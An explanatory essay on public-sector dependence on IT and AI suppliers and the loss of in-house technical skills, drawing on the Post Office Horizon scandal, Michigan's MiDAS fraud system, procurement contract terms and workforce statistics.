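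Agencies lost their own experts, and often even the "intelligent customer" who could judge what a contractor was offering. Before 2010, many officials had no internet access at work and had to go home to look at their own department's online services. In an earlier comparison of seven countries, Margetts, Dunleavy and others found that digital government made less progress where contractors held disproportionate power. Seven countries is a small sample, and poor organisation within government might explain both the contractors' power and the slow progress.

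Two crises weakened the contractors' control. After the financial crash, the British government set up the Government Digital Service to cut the cost of running services. The new body grew to 800 staff, built services with departments and opposed any IT contract above £100 million. The ten largest suppliers' share of the market fell from 53 per cent in 2013 to 39 per cent in 2015. In the United States, the website for President Obama's health insurance reform crashed within hours of its launch in 2013. Engineers from Silicon Valley helped to fix it, and the White House then created the US Digital Service, which the second Trump administration turned into DOGE in 2025.

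Cloud computing also helped, because it made departments hire people who understood their own systems. A cloud customer has to work out which services it needs and how they fit together, while a systems integrator would take over everything.

The government only partly escaped its suppliers' control. The British Treasury and the big spending departments noticed the Digital Service's growth, and the Service shrank after 2015. HMRC had meanwhile said it would replace Aspire and take more control of its technology. Eight years later, Capgemini won a £235 million contract to look after what was left of Aspire. Earlier, Capgemini would let HMRC transfer some Aspire services only if HMRC extended others.

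Departments also acquired new dependencies. In December 2023 Amazon's cloud division began three-year contracts with HMRC, the Home Office and the benefits ministry, worth nearly £894 million in total. The fall in the top ten suppliers' market share shows that the government paid a wider range of firms, but an agency can be just as unable to check the systems of ten small suppliers as those of one large one. The return of technical staff to departments, which Margetts and Dunleavy also describe, is better evidence that officials regained some control.

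### Cloud companies and the market in public data

Späth and Molinero Junior study the newer dependence in the US federal government, which they call "infrastructural capture". They describe a loop in which an agency hands a complex task to a more capable company and comes to depend on it. The dependence gives the company political influence, which it uses to win more of the next round of outsourcing. They distinguish privatisation, in which a company performs a state function, from state capture, in which a company gains power over the state's decisions. Privatisation can lead to capture but doesn't have to.

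There is plenty of evidence that the federal government depends on its cloud providers. Forecasters expect federal spending on cloud services to rise from about $17 billion in 2024 to at least $30 billion in 2028. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the cloud market. Providers have offered the government discounts of up to 75 per cent, which make it cheaper to adopt their services but don't indicate what it would cost to leave. Federal technology managers expect to make more use of multiple clouds, but Späth and Molinero Junior argue that this only spreads the dependence over more companies.

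There is less evidence that companies use this leverage. In the clearest example, Elon Musk threatened to retire the SpaceX capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the space station during a public quarrel with President Trump in 2025. The analysis of cloud computing includes no comparable threat. A supplier's power also depends on what the agency rents. A company that only stores the council's housing records could cause serious disruption by switching off its machines, but it has no say in how the council ranks applicants. A company that supplies the ranking formula can leave officials unable to check a decision, even without threatening anyone.

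Some firms go further and make public data or public services part of their own product. Baykurt (2024), in *Corporate Capture*, calls them "capture corporations", to distinguish them from companies that merely try to influence government. From her interviews with American firms of this kind, Baykurt identifies three mechanisms:

- *data capture*, in which a firm collects and combines public datasets;
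- *value capture*, in which it reworks a public service into units that a computer can process;
- *regulatory capture*, which here means that it turns public data into assets for a market.

Her essay describes how the US communications regulator hired a firm, CostQuest, in 2022 to overhaul the national broadband map, which guides the distribution of federal money. Public bodies contributed to the database, but it is proprietary, and even public institutions must pay for a licence to use it. An official who doubts the map's figures for a rural county may therefore have to pay CostQuest to check them. The essay also describes Toronto, where the payments company PayIt takes a portion of each property tax bill or parking fine that residents pay through its platform. To leave, the city would have to move both its residents and its revenue off the platform.

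A third example is weaker, because the public body didn't lose the use of its own information. In 2019 Britain's National Health Service gave Amazon free use of valuable health information to build products. Critics objected to the secrecy of the deal, but officials replied that it included no patient data and that the information was already online.

The executives Baykurt interviewed know how their firms make money, but they are less reliable sources on what happens inside the agencies. A founder may sincerely believe the product has made a city more capable even if a clerk there can no longer correct a bill.

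### The Post Office Horizon case

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting and stocktaking system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to check their cash regularly against the amount Horizon calculated they should have. The Post Office held them personally liable for any shortfall.

A software fault could look like theft. In a simplified example, a customer pays in £1,000 and Horizon records the payment twice. The till holds £1,000 but Horizon's records show £2,000, so the subpostmaster appears to have taken the difference. Nothing in the branch can show which figure is right, because the cash is correct and the mistake is in records that the subpostmaster cannot inspect.

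The Post Office prosecuted many of these people itself. Its prosecutions based on Horizon led to more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Margetts and Dunleavy put the number of prosecuted postmasters at 900. Other public bodies also brought cases, which may explain some of the difference.

Fujitsu knew much more than the courts did. Margetts and Dunleavy report that it had described its audit data as "gold standard" but later admitted withholding evidence of errors known from as early as 1999. It also received extra payments for supplying data for the prosecutions. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters as an MP, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that Fujitsu had an office for altering subpostmasters' balances and amending the program (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Arbuthnot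 of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). If someone at Fujitsu could change a branch's figures, a shortfall was not good evidence against the subpostmaster.

How much the Post Office knew is less clear. Margetts and Dunleavy write that for two decades neither its management nor the subpostmasters had reliable accounts, which makes the Post Office look like Fujitsu's victim. But the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams found, in the first volume of its report in July 2025, that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data were always accurate.

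Both accounts can be true. Managers may have had no correct figures and still have had ample warning, from hundreds of subpostmasters, that the figures they had were unreliable. But the Post Office was also the creditor and the prosecutor, so every fault it confirmed would have cost it money and cast doubt on the convictions it had already won. A better contract with Fujitsu could have given the Post Office the error records, but it would not have made managers want to read them.

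A change in the law of evidence made it easier to rely on computer records without checking the computer. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for this change during the Commission's consultation.

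Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. But Fujitsu held the records that might have shown a fault in Horizon, and subpostmasters needed them to rebut the presumption.

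The old rule might not have protected them. The Post Office could have called a Fujitsu witness to confirm that Horizon was working, and Fujitsu praised its own data so highly that it would probably have provided one. But the witness would have had to say so in court, where the defence could have asked about known errors.

It took High Court litigation, with trials from 2018, to prove that Horizon's errors had caused phantom losses. Computer Weekly reports that hundreds of people have since had their convictions overturned, most of them through an Act of Parliament in 2024. According to the UK government's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), the inquiry recommended that ministers explain publicly what "full and fair" redress means, and suggested compensation equal to what a civil court would award.

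Reform of the presumption has been slow. The government called for evidence in January 2025. It wanted any new rule to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Otherwise, prosecutors in fraud and rape cases might have to prove that every phone worked.

Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption in March 2026. Under her amendment, a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot supported her and cited a letter in which the minister described stricter practice abroad. In France, for example, the party relying on digital evidence must show that it is reliable and unaltered,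 and German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has met formal test protocols.

But he had also met the minister and got the impression that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, saying that much would depend on the details of those rules and of the guidance to prosecutors. The bill became law without her amendment on 29 April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

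Public bodies have found it hard to stop using Fujitsu. Margetts and Dunleavy count more than £4 billion in government contracts awarded to the company since 2019, when its part in Horizon's defects was already public. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment towards compensation "immediately", according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reported that one of the contracts to replace Horizon was still unsigned that month.

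### What a contract can secure

A public body can lose its ability to check an automated system through the contract it signs, so it should be able to keep that ability by signing a better one. Protective terms exist for nearly every stage of dependence on a supplier, but each also requires something of the buyer.

| Contract term | What the agency gains | What it needs in order to use the term |
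|---|---|---|
| Audit right | Permission to inspect the system and the supplier's error records | Someone who knows which records to ask for |
| Access to code and data | Sight of the rules and inputs behind a result | People who can run and test the program |
| Portability | Records that another supplier can read | A trial export long before the contract ends |
| Prices for changes fixed in advance | A known cost for correcting an error | Someone who can specify the correction |
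| Notice of updates | Time to test a new version before it takes effect | Old cases with known right answers |

An audit right would have let the Post Office send its own experts to read Fujitsu's list of known errors. The courts' presumption that computers work correctly would not have prevented this, and the audit right would have cost far less than the compensation. Portability is the contract term that agencies most often address too late, and an export that nobody has tested may lack half the historical records.

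The European Commission has promoted model clauses that public buyers can add to AI contracts, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The 2025 edition requires the supplier to manage risks, keep logs and technical documentation, and help the buyer explain the system's results, and it gives the buyer a right to audit. These terms are good for seeing how a system works, but they are voluntary. The clauses also leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the rest of the contract, where much of the lock-in arises, so a council could adopt every clause and still pay £40,000 for each change.

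The US government has addressed lock-in more directly. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, which instructs agencies to negotiate terms on data portability, ownership, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. An executive order of July 2025 requires the large language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It is much harder to test whether a model is neutral than whether a file opens in another program, so that requirement relies heavily on the buyer's judgement.

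### Whether an unskilled buyer can regulate by contract

The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells thinks governments are asking far too much of contracts. In *AI regulation by contract*, a 2022 submission to a UK parliamentary committee, he argues that regulating suppliers by contract requires at least clear obligations, effective means of enforcement, and public bodies able to set, monitor and enforce the terms. He found that British policy met none of these conditions.

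Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges*, argues that no law could sensibly fix one level of accuracy for every use of a technology, so each buyer has to set its own. Suppose a council requires its housing system to assess 90 per cent of applicants correctly. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are disabled. The system correctly assesses 870 of the other 900 but only 45 of the 100 disabled applicants. With 915 correct assessments, it meets the contract, although it is wrong about more than half of the disabled applicants. An experienced buyer would have set a minimum accuracy for each group, the period over which to measure it, and the number of faulty results in a row to tolerate.

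These questions keep coming up while the system is in use, so the buyer is effectively negotiating for years. A supplier with more skill and money than the buyer can influence the answers. The supplier often assesses its own compliance, using technical standards that its industry helped to write. The people who enforce the contract usually did not negotiate it. They work in the unit that uses the system and may waive an accuracy requirement to meet their own targets.

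British guidance of the time told buyers to try to address flaws and bias in their data before approaching suppliers, and suggested that data scientists lead the work. Most buyers had no data scientists, and the civil service had close to 4,000 vacancies in data and technology. The government responded with a purchasing framework, worth an estimated £200 million over 42 months, through which agencies could hire outside AI experts. Sanchez-Graells argues that relying on outside experts makes the agencies' weakness worse. Consultants leave with what they have learned, several agencies may pay separately for the same advice, and a firm that advises on one purchase may sell the system in the next.

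Public bodies can share the cost of checking a system by buying it together. Many small councils cannot afford a thorough technical evaluation at £60,000, but thirty of them could share one for £2,000 each. They would also see one another's errors, so they could recognise a strange ranking in one town as part of a pattern. The British framework was a form of joint purchasing, but what agencies shared was a list of vetted suppliers. Each agency ran its own small competition among those suppliers and managed its own contract. Joint purchasing solves the problem only if the members also share the people who test the system and enforce the terms. Even then, a mistake in the shared system will affect all thirty councils.

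Agencies can also build systems themselves. Margetts and Dunleavy cite a Stanford study of AI in US federal agencies, which found that the agencies' own technologists had produced 53 per cent of the uses examined. Building in-house is evidently feasible for a large agency, but Cohen and colleagues add that smaller ones often lack the staff, even when their work is critical. Building in-house also does not guarantee that officials can check a system, since the Dutch tax authority hid its scorecard from its own caseworkers. It does remove the trade-secret clause and the supplier's bill, and the agency no longer needs a supplier's agreement to inspect or change the system.

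Sanchez-Graells also wants more spending on in-house skills and less on consultants. Until those skills are built, which takes years, he would have an independent regulator approve every public-sector AI project before it starts. Exemptions would come later, for well-understood uses and for agencies that had proved their competence. The regulator would have to hire from the same small pool of experts and could easily become a bottleneck. Even so, one competent team is easier to assemble than several hundred, and its performance targets wouldn't depend on the systems it judged.

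His objection seems right about an isolated buyer with no technical staff. It is weaker against the contract terms themselves, because an agency that later hires skilled staff can do little to check a system if earlier officials signed away the right to inspect it.

### When the supplier replaces the model

An agency that uses generative AI usually sends text to a model on the supplier's computers and receives text back. The supplier decides which version of the model runs and when to retire it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from its consumer service, then restored one for paying users after many users complained. Business customers usually get more notice, but they too must eventually switch to a newer model.

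Few companies can afford to train the leading models, and some of them are cloud providers or are funded by one. Margetts and Dunleavy note that Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI, largely to pay for computing. A department that buys its model from one firm and its storage from another may therefore depend on the same company for both. The starting price is also low. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency announced that federal agencies could use a business version of ChatGPT for a year for $1 each. An agency can learn little from that price about what it will pay once its forms, instructions and habits are all built around one product.

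Späth and Molinero Junior write that the American state has outsourced its "muscles" and is now outsourcing its "nervous system". The metaphor overstates most office uses, but even a simple tool can shape what an official knows. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise appeal letters. Before launch, staff compare 500 summaries with the original letters and find that 10 of them, or 2 per cent, omit an important medical fact. The office accepts the risk. In June the supplier switches to a newer model that writes better and handles long letters well, but omits such a fact in 5 per cent of cases. The caseworkers don't notice the increase in omissions because they see only the summaries, which are now better written.

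If the office runs its test again, it should find about 25 omissions instead of 10, a clear increase. With only 50 saved letters, it would expect one omission before the change and two or three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An office that wants to check each new model needs a large set of old cases with answers that people have verified, and must keep it from the supplier so that no one can train a model on it. It also needs time to run the test, which is why notice of updates matters so much in these contracts. The American memorandum of April 2025 tells agencies to seek notice before a supplier adds new AI features, but this helps little if an agency has no test to run.

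An agency can avoid forced changes by running an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the numbers that determine its output. The model then stays the same until the agency replaces it, and auditors can rerun an old case on the version that handled it. But the agency has to provide the computers, fix security problems and employ people who can tell when the model has become too old for the job.

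## How public bodies lose technical skills and try to rebuild them

An agency with a good contract and its own copy of a model still needs people who can tell when an output is wrong. That takes both technical knowledge and knowledge of the cases. A data analyst may see that a program flags twice as many claims as last year, but it takes someone who has handled claims to realise that the rise comes from laid-off builders who have done nothing wrong. Agencies lose technical knowledge when they outsource their computing or pay too little to fill technical posts. They lose knowledge of the cases less visibly, because automation takes over the routine work from which caseworkers learned it.

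### From street level to system level

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives the best-known account of how the work changes. It starts with the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals directly with the public and has real freedom in deciding cases. It then follows the Dutch student grants office from the 1960s to about 2000.

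At first, the officials who awarded student grants knew most of their students. They rang students to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept no proper accounts. They could also be unfair. Girls might get smaller grants because they could sew their own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education.

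Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters. Each step the office automated forced it to standardise the step before, since a program that prints decisions needs a fixed set to choose from. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a *screen-level* bureaucracy. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear as well. In the *system-level* bureaucracy that was taking shape, the designers and legal specialists who turn the law into code make the important choices, but never handle an individual student's case.

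Dutch speeding fines changed much faster, in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. The agency's staff checked addresses and handled payments but made no legal judgements. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. At first, the penalty notices didn't include the agency's telephone number.

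Bovens and Zouridis see some benefits in automation. Automated decisions don't depend on whether an official saw an applicant arrive by car, and they cite research in similar agencies which found that decisions became legally sounder with support from expert systems. They worry more about who controls the designers. The designers of the student grants system, for example, built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

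*Automated Discretion*, a 2020 update by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, reports that computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and decide about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handle the rest, such as possible fraud and cases with a foreign element. The paper also describes research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that computerisation led work instructions and management reports to replace personal contact between front-line staff and the lawyers and policymakers behind them. Caseworkers could once mention informally that a rule was producing silly results, but the reports can cover only problems that somebody anticipated.

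This division of labour also makes it hard to train new staff. Caseworkers learn what an honest but untidy claim looks like by handling hundreds of them. If the computer handles the ordinary claims, new recruits learn to use the software and see only the unusual cases. The experts who decide objections learned the job under the old arrangement and will eventually retire. This argument is an inference from how the work is organised. The Dutch cases show how jobs changed but do not measure how many errors the remaining staff missed. The systematic review *Digital discretion* suggests that computerising officials' discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

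### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency laid off 400 full- and part-time employees, a third of its workforce, according to Bridge Magazine. About a year later, in October 2013, it began using a $47 million computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Its tasks included detecting fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits.

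The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* explains how MiDAS worked. The system compared what claimants and their employers had reported, and if the two differed it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who used the website had 10 days to reply and the rest had 14. If they did not reply, the system found that they had committed fraud. It also found fraud if they ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said elsewhere on the form that they had not meant to mislead anyone. (A lawyer for the claimants told Bridge Magazine that one of these answers was "I needed the money".) MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If people didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and then the agency took part of their wages.

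Fraud requires intent, and nothing in the program could establish it. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it only followed logic trees, which are chains of if-then questions. The agency wrote the logic trees, and its supplier, FAST Enterprises, coded them. So officials could see and change all the rules, unlike the imaginary council that couldn't see its housing formula.

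Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows how the steps worked together. She drew benefits in the first half of 2013, and her former employer objected that she had left voluntarily. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she had stopped reading closely because she was no longer claiming benefits. A year later MiDAS found fraud because she hadn't replied, and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

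The system also wrongly averaged people's earnings over a whole quarter. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 before he was laid off and nothing in the rest of that 13-week quarter. The system treated this as about $724 a week for the whole quarter, so he appeared to have been working while he claimed benefits. Grifka went to the agency's office three times with his pay stubs and layoff notice. He says the staff told him to fill in more paperwork and that somebody might look at it. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging mistake with yearly income.

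The idea of spreading earnings came from CSG, a consulting firm the state had hired. CSG recommended it for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant gave credible figures. It also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. That hesitation had probably protected some innocent people. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, but the agency ignored that advice.

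The agency later reviewed its findings of fraud, with these results:

| Review | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, cases the computer decided alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| 2017, cases the computer decided alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| 2017, cases the computer passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People usually quote the 93 per cent figure, but it came from 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The 2017 figures, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover every case in which the claimant had not appealed. Taken together, they show that the agency reversed about 70 per cent of its findings. In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to cheat, so they may have owed a repayment but not the penalty or the label of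 fraudster. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, in *Governing with AI*, write that AI falsely accused nearly 40,000 people in Michigan. The number is about right, but the findings they attribute to AI came from logic trees that a clerk could have followed on paper, more slowly, with the same results.

The agency reversed 44 per cent of the cases that an investigator had handled, which is the most useful figure for judging the value of skill. These cases held up better than those the computer decided alone, though this may partly be because the computer passed on different kinds of cases. Midway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72 per cent of the reversals in cases with staff involvement came from averaging wages over a quarter. The court also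 noted that staff could make findings using the same logic trees as the computer. Even a careful investigator who applies the program's rule will repeat its mistake.

The layoffs left fewer people to read files and answer the phone, which must have made errors harder to correct. But they don't explain everything, because some people in the agency did see the problem. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency who headed its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". A law professor told Bridge Magazine that agency staff had warned him about the computer in 2014. Fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014. That should have worried any manager who saw the figures,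 but one who expected the system to catch more fraud could read them as success. The fraud cases also brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state's fund of penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

The agency's director switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. That November the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice had broken federal rules. A federal settlement in early 2017 ended the spreading of income, and the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. In a separate class action, the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment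 Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the class at about 3,000 people, far fewer than the number whose findings the agency had reversed. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that a federal appeals court sharply criticised the system in 2023 but spared the agency's leaders a trial.

Michigan has since banned findings of fraud that rest only on discrepancies a computer has identified. The state's unemployment agency found it harder to regain practical control of its computer system. When the pandemic began in 2020, the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims, freezing people's payments for weeks or months, according to Bridge Michigan. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that an ageing system and dependence on its vendor had limited its ability to make necessary changes.

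### What the figures on skills measure

It would help to know how many agencies are as short of skills as Michigan's was, but the many available figures measure quite different things.

One way to measure a government's technical skills is to count its specialist staff. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a reply from the British technology ministry to MPs, says that digital, data and cyber staff make up 5 per cent of the civil service and that the government wants 10 per cent by 2030. Computer Weekly's *The digital education problem at the heart of government transformation* put the share at 4 per cent in 2022, against an industry average of 8 to 12 per cent. The share has therefore risen by about one percentage point in more than three years, and must rise by another five points in about four years to meet the target.

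Britain's National Audit Office found that in 2023–24 one in three of the government's cyber security roles was vacant or held by temporary staff, as Computer Weekly reported. Seventy per cent of specialist security architects were on temporary contracts. Departments told the auditors that salaries and slow recruitment made it hard to hire and keep people. Counting temporary staff as a gap makes sense because, like consultants, they take what they have learned with them when they leave.

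The shortage is most severe among buyers. About 6,000 British civil servants work in procurement, but DIGIT reports that auditors found only 120 people with a digital focus in the central purchasing agency and four working on digital purchasing in the central data office. Members of the government's finance profession also rated systems and digital among their weakest skills in a September 2025 self-assessment with 4,920 submissions, according to Global Government Forum's *Watchdog sets out biggest challenges facing UK government finance teams*. Self-ratings show where people feel unsure, but they can't identify people who are confident and wrong.

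International bodies say more about what governments do and need than about the skills they have. Around 70 per cent of countries use AI in their internal processes, according to OECD figures cited by Régis and colleagues. In *Competences and governance practices for artificial intelligence in the public sector*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Medaglia, Mikalef and Tangi (2024) identify 56 competences that public bodies need. They drew these from 48 documents, a workshop with 40 experts, and 19 interviews at seven European public organisations. Fewer than half of the competences (25) are technical, while 16 are managerial and 15 concern policy, law and ethics. The list shows what informed people think officials should know, but not how many officials know it.

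These figures show that governments are trying to hire from a small pool of specialists while short of money, but they don't measure whether anybody can check an automated decision. A vacancy for a network engineer counts the same as one for the person who would have tested MiDAS. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* describes the pressure to cut costs and recruit digital specialists at the same time. The easiest way to do both is to pay for the specialists by cutting caseworkers, but then the agency loses the people who know what a normal claim looks like.

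### What each official needs to know

Most officials will never need to build a model, and 56 competences are too many for any one person. The skills an official needs depend on the job, but a single example covers many of them.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1 per cent, or 100, are fraudulent. A test catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones, so it flags 90 fraudulent claims and 990 honest ones. Of these 1,080 flagged claims, one in 12 is fraudulent. The share was one in four in the earlier housing benefit example. It is lower here because fraud is rarer and the test wrongly flags more honest claims.

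If a caseworker reviewed every flag and was right nine times out of ten, which would be very good, they would confirm 81 of the 90 fraudulent claims and wrongly confirm 99 of the 990 honest ones. Even after careful human review, the agency would accuse more innocent people than guilty ones. This assumes that the flag doesn't influence the caseworker, but it probably will because of automation bias.

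| Role | What to know | What it means for the 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Base rates (how common fraud is) and error rates | A flag is a reason to read the file. Eleven times out of 12 the claim will be honest. |
| Manager | Testing, and drift (a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change) | Check a random sample of flags each month and find out why if the share that proves correct falls. |
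| Buyer | Contract and data terms | Ask for the outcome of every flag and for the false-flag rate in each group of claimants. |
| Minister | Which questions to ask | How many honest people did we flag? What happens to those who don't reply? Who can switch it off? |

Managers have the hardest statistical job, which is noticing when a test has become less accurate. Suppose the economy changes, more honest people have irregular hours, and the test begins to flag 20 per cent of honest claims. The number of flags nearly doubles, to 2,070, but only 90 of them are correct. Managers who see only the total could mistake the rise for more fraud or better detection. A manager who has 200 random flags investigated properly each month would expect about 17 to be correct before the change and about 9 after it. One month with only 9 could be chance, but two or three in a row would be strong evidence that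 something had changed.

It's much harder to find out how much fraud the test misses. Only 10 of the 8,920 claims it didn't flag are fraudulent, so a random sample of 200 unflagged claims would usually contain none. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier who promises to catch 90 per cent of fraud how it knows. "Accuracy" is also a poor contract requirement. This test is 90 per cent accurate because it classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99 per cent accurate.

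The minister can ask these questions without knowing any mathematics, and in Michigan the question about people who don't reply would have exposed the worst rule in the system. But ministers and members of parliament also need a source of advice that does not depend on the industry. Andrews, in *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness*, calls this "discursive capacity", a government's ability to define a problem in its own terms. He mentions that Facebook was among the presenters when a committee of British MPs held a private introductory seminar on algorithms. Facebook knew the subject, but it also had an interest in which questions the MPs went on to ask.

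### Training, hiring and the duty of AI literacy

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have enough "AI literacy". What counts as enough depends on what the staff already know and on the people the system will affect. The duty has applied to public bodies as well as companies since February 2025, but it sets no syllabus or exam. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening it, so that the Commission and member states would only encourage organisations to train their staff. Agencies should check the Act's current text before relying on the stricter wording.

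Either version leaves a gap, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. MiDAS did as much damage as any statistical model described so far, but it followed logic trees written by officials, so a similar system would probably fall outside the literacy duty. An agency would do better to train everyone who handles automated decisions, whatever technology produces them.

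Britain relies more on hiring and on making digital work a proper career. The letter to the Public Accounts Committee lists 2,000 apprenticeships by 2030, more places on the graduate scheme for digital specialists, and a separate pay scale that 36 organisations have adopted. The pay scale may matter most, since departments named salaries as a barrier. The committee had also called for training all 6,000 procurement staff to work with digital specialists, according to Computer Weekly.

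Régis and colleagues recommend that each government set up a central team with technical, legal, policy and front-line experience. The team would help agencies from the first idea for a system onwards, and step in when a system needs correcting or withdrawing. Such a team might have helped in Michigan, where a lawyer objected to the rules and front-line staff saw their effects, but neither could stop the system. But the next government can fairly easily abolish a central team, as the closure of US federal technology teams showed.

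The targets for these schemes count apprentices, posts and participating organisations, but don't measure whether anyone has become better at noticing wrong decisions. Each competence on Medaglia and colleagues' list is likewise only a hypothesis about what makes officials better at their jobs. In the apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its large mistakes, so a course that explains how models work may not improve checking.

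An agency could evaluate the training with a simple test. It could give 100 old files, 20 of which the system got wrong, to caseworkers with and without the training, then count both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they wrongly overrule. In an invented example, untrained caseworkers catch 8 of the 20 errors and wrongly overrule 5 of the 80 correct outputs, which leaves 17 wrong decisions. Trained caseworkers catch 15 errors but, having learned to be suspicious, wrongly overrule 20 correct outputs, which leaves 25. The training would still look successful if the agency counted only course certificates or errors caught.

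### Laypersons and technologists

Training also assumes that officials see the subject as their responsibility. In *Practitioner Interventions in Data Power*, by Beresford, Muis and colleagues, Elise Renkema and Iris Muis describe their work with elected councillors in the Netherlands, including four two-hour classes in Utrecht on data, algorithms and democratic control. Many councillors described themselves as laypersons. Some doubted they could make decisions about algorithms, and others thought such decisions were a technical matter for the administration and not their concern. A typical remark was "I do not even know how to properly operate my own laptop". Renkema and Muis add that people often don't regard politics as a safe place to learn or make mistakes.

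Their evidence is informal and comes from councillors they met through teaching. They don't report whether the classes led anyone to question a system more effectively. But the attitude they describe is easy to recognise, and it rests on a mistake about what needs expertise. Councillors vote on bridges without being engineers. Whether silence should count as fraud, or how many honest families an agency may investigate to catch one cheat, is a political question even when the answer is written in code. A councillor who leaves that question to the experts is still making a political decision, which is to accept whatever the designers chose.

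Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, warns of the opposite danger, that governments hand too many decisions about AI to technologists. He is a computer scientist who was then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, an American free-market research institute. His main example is a task force that Congress set up to study a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. The law required its 12 members to be technical experts. Their 104-page report included detailed plans for running the resource but, by his count, only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve, which was whether the cost of computing kept smaller players out. That is a question for economists, and he cites market research suggesting that in most cases cost did not exclude them.

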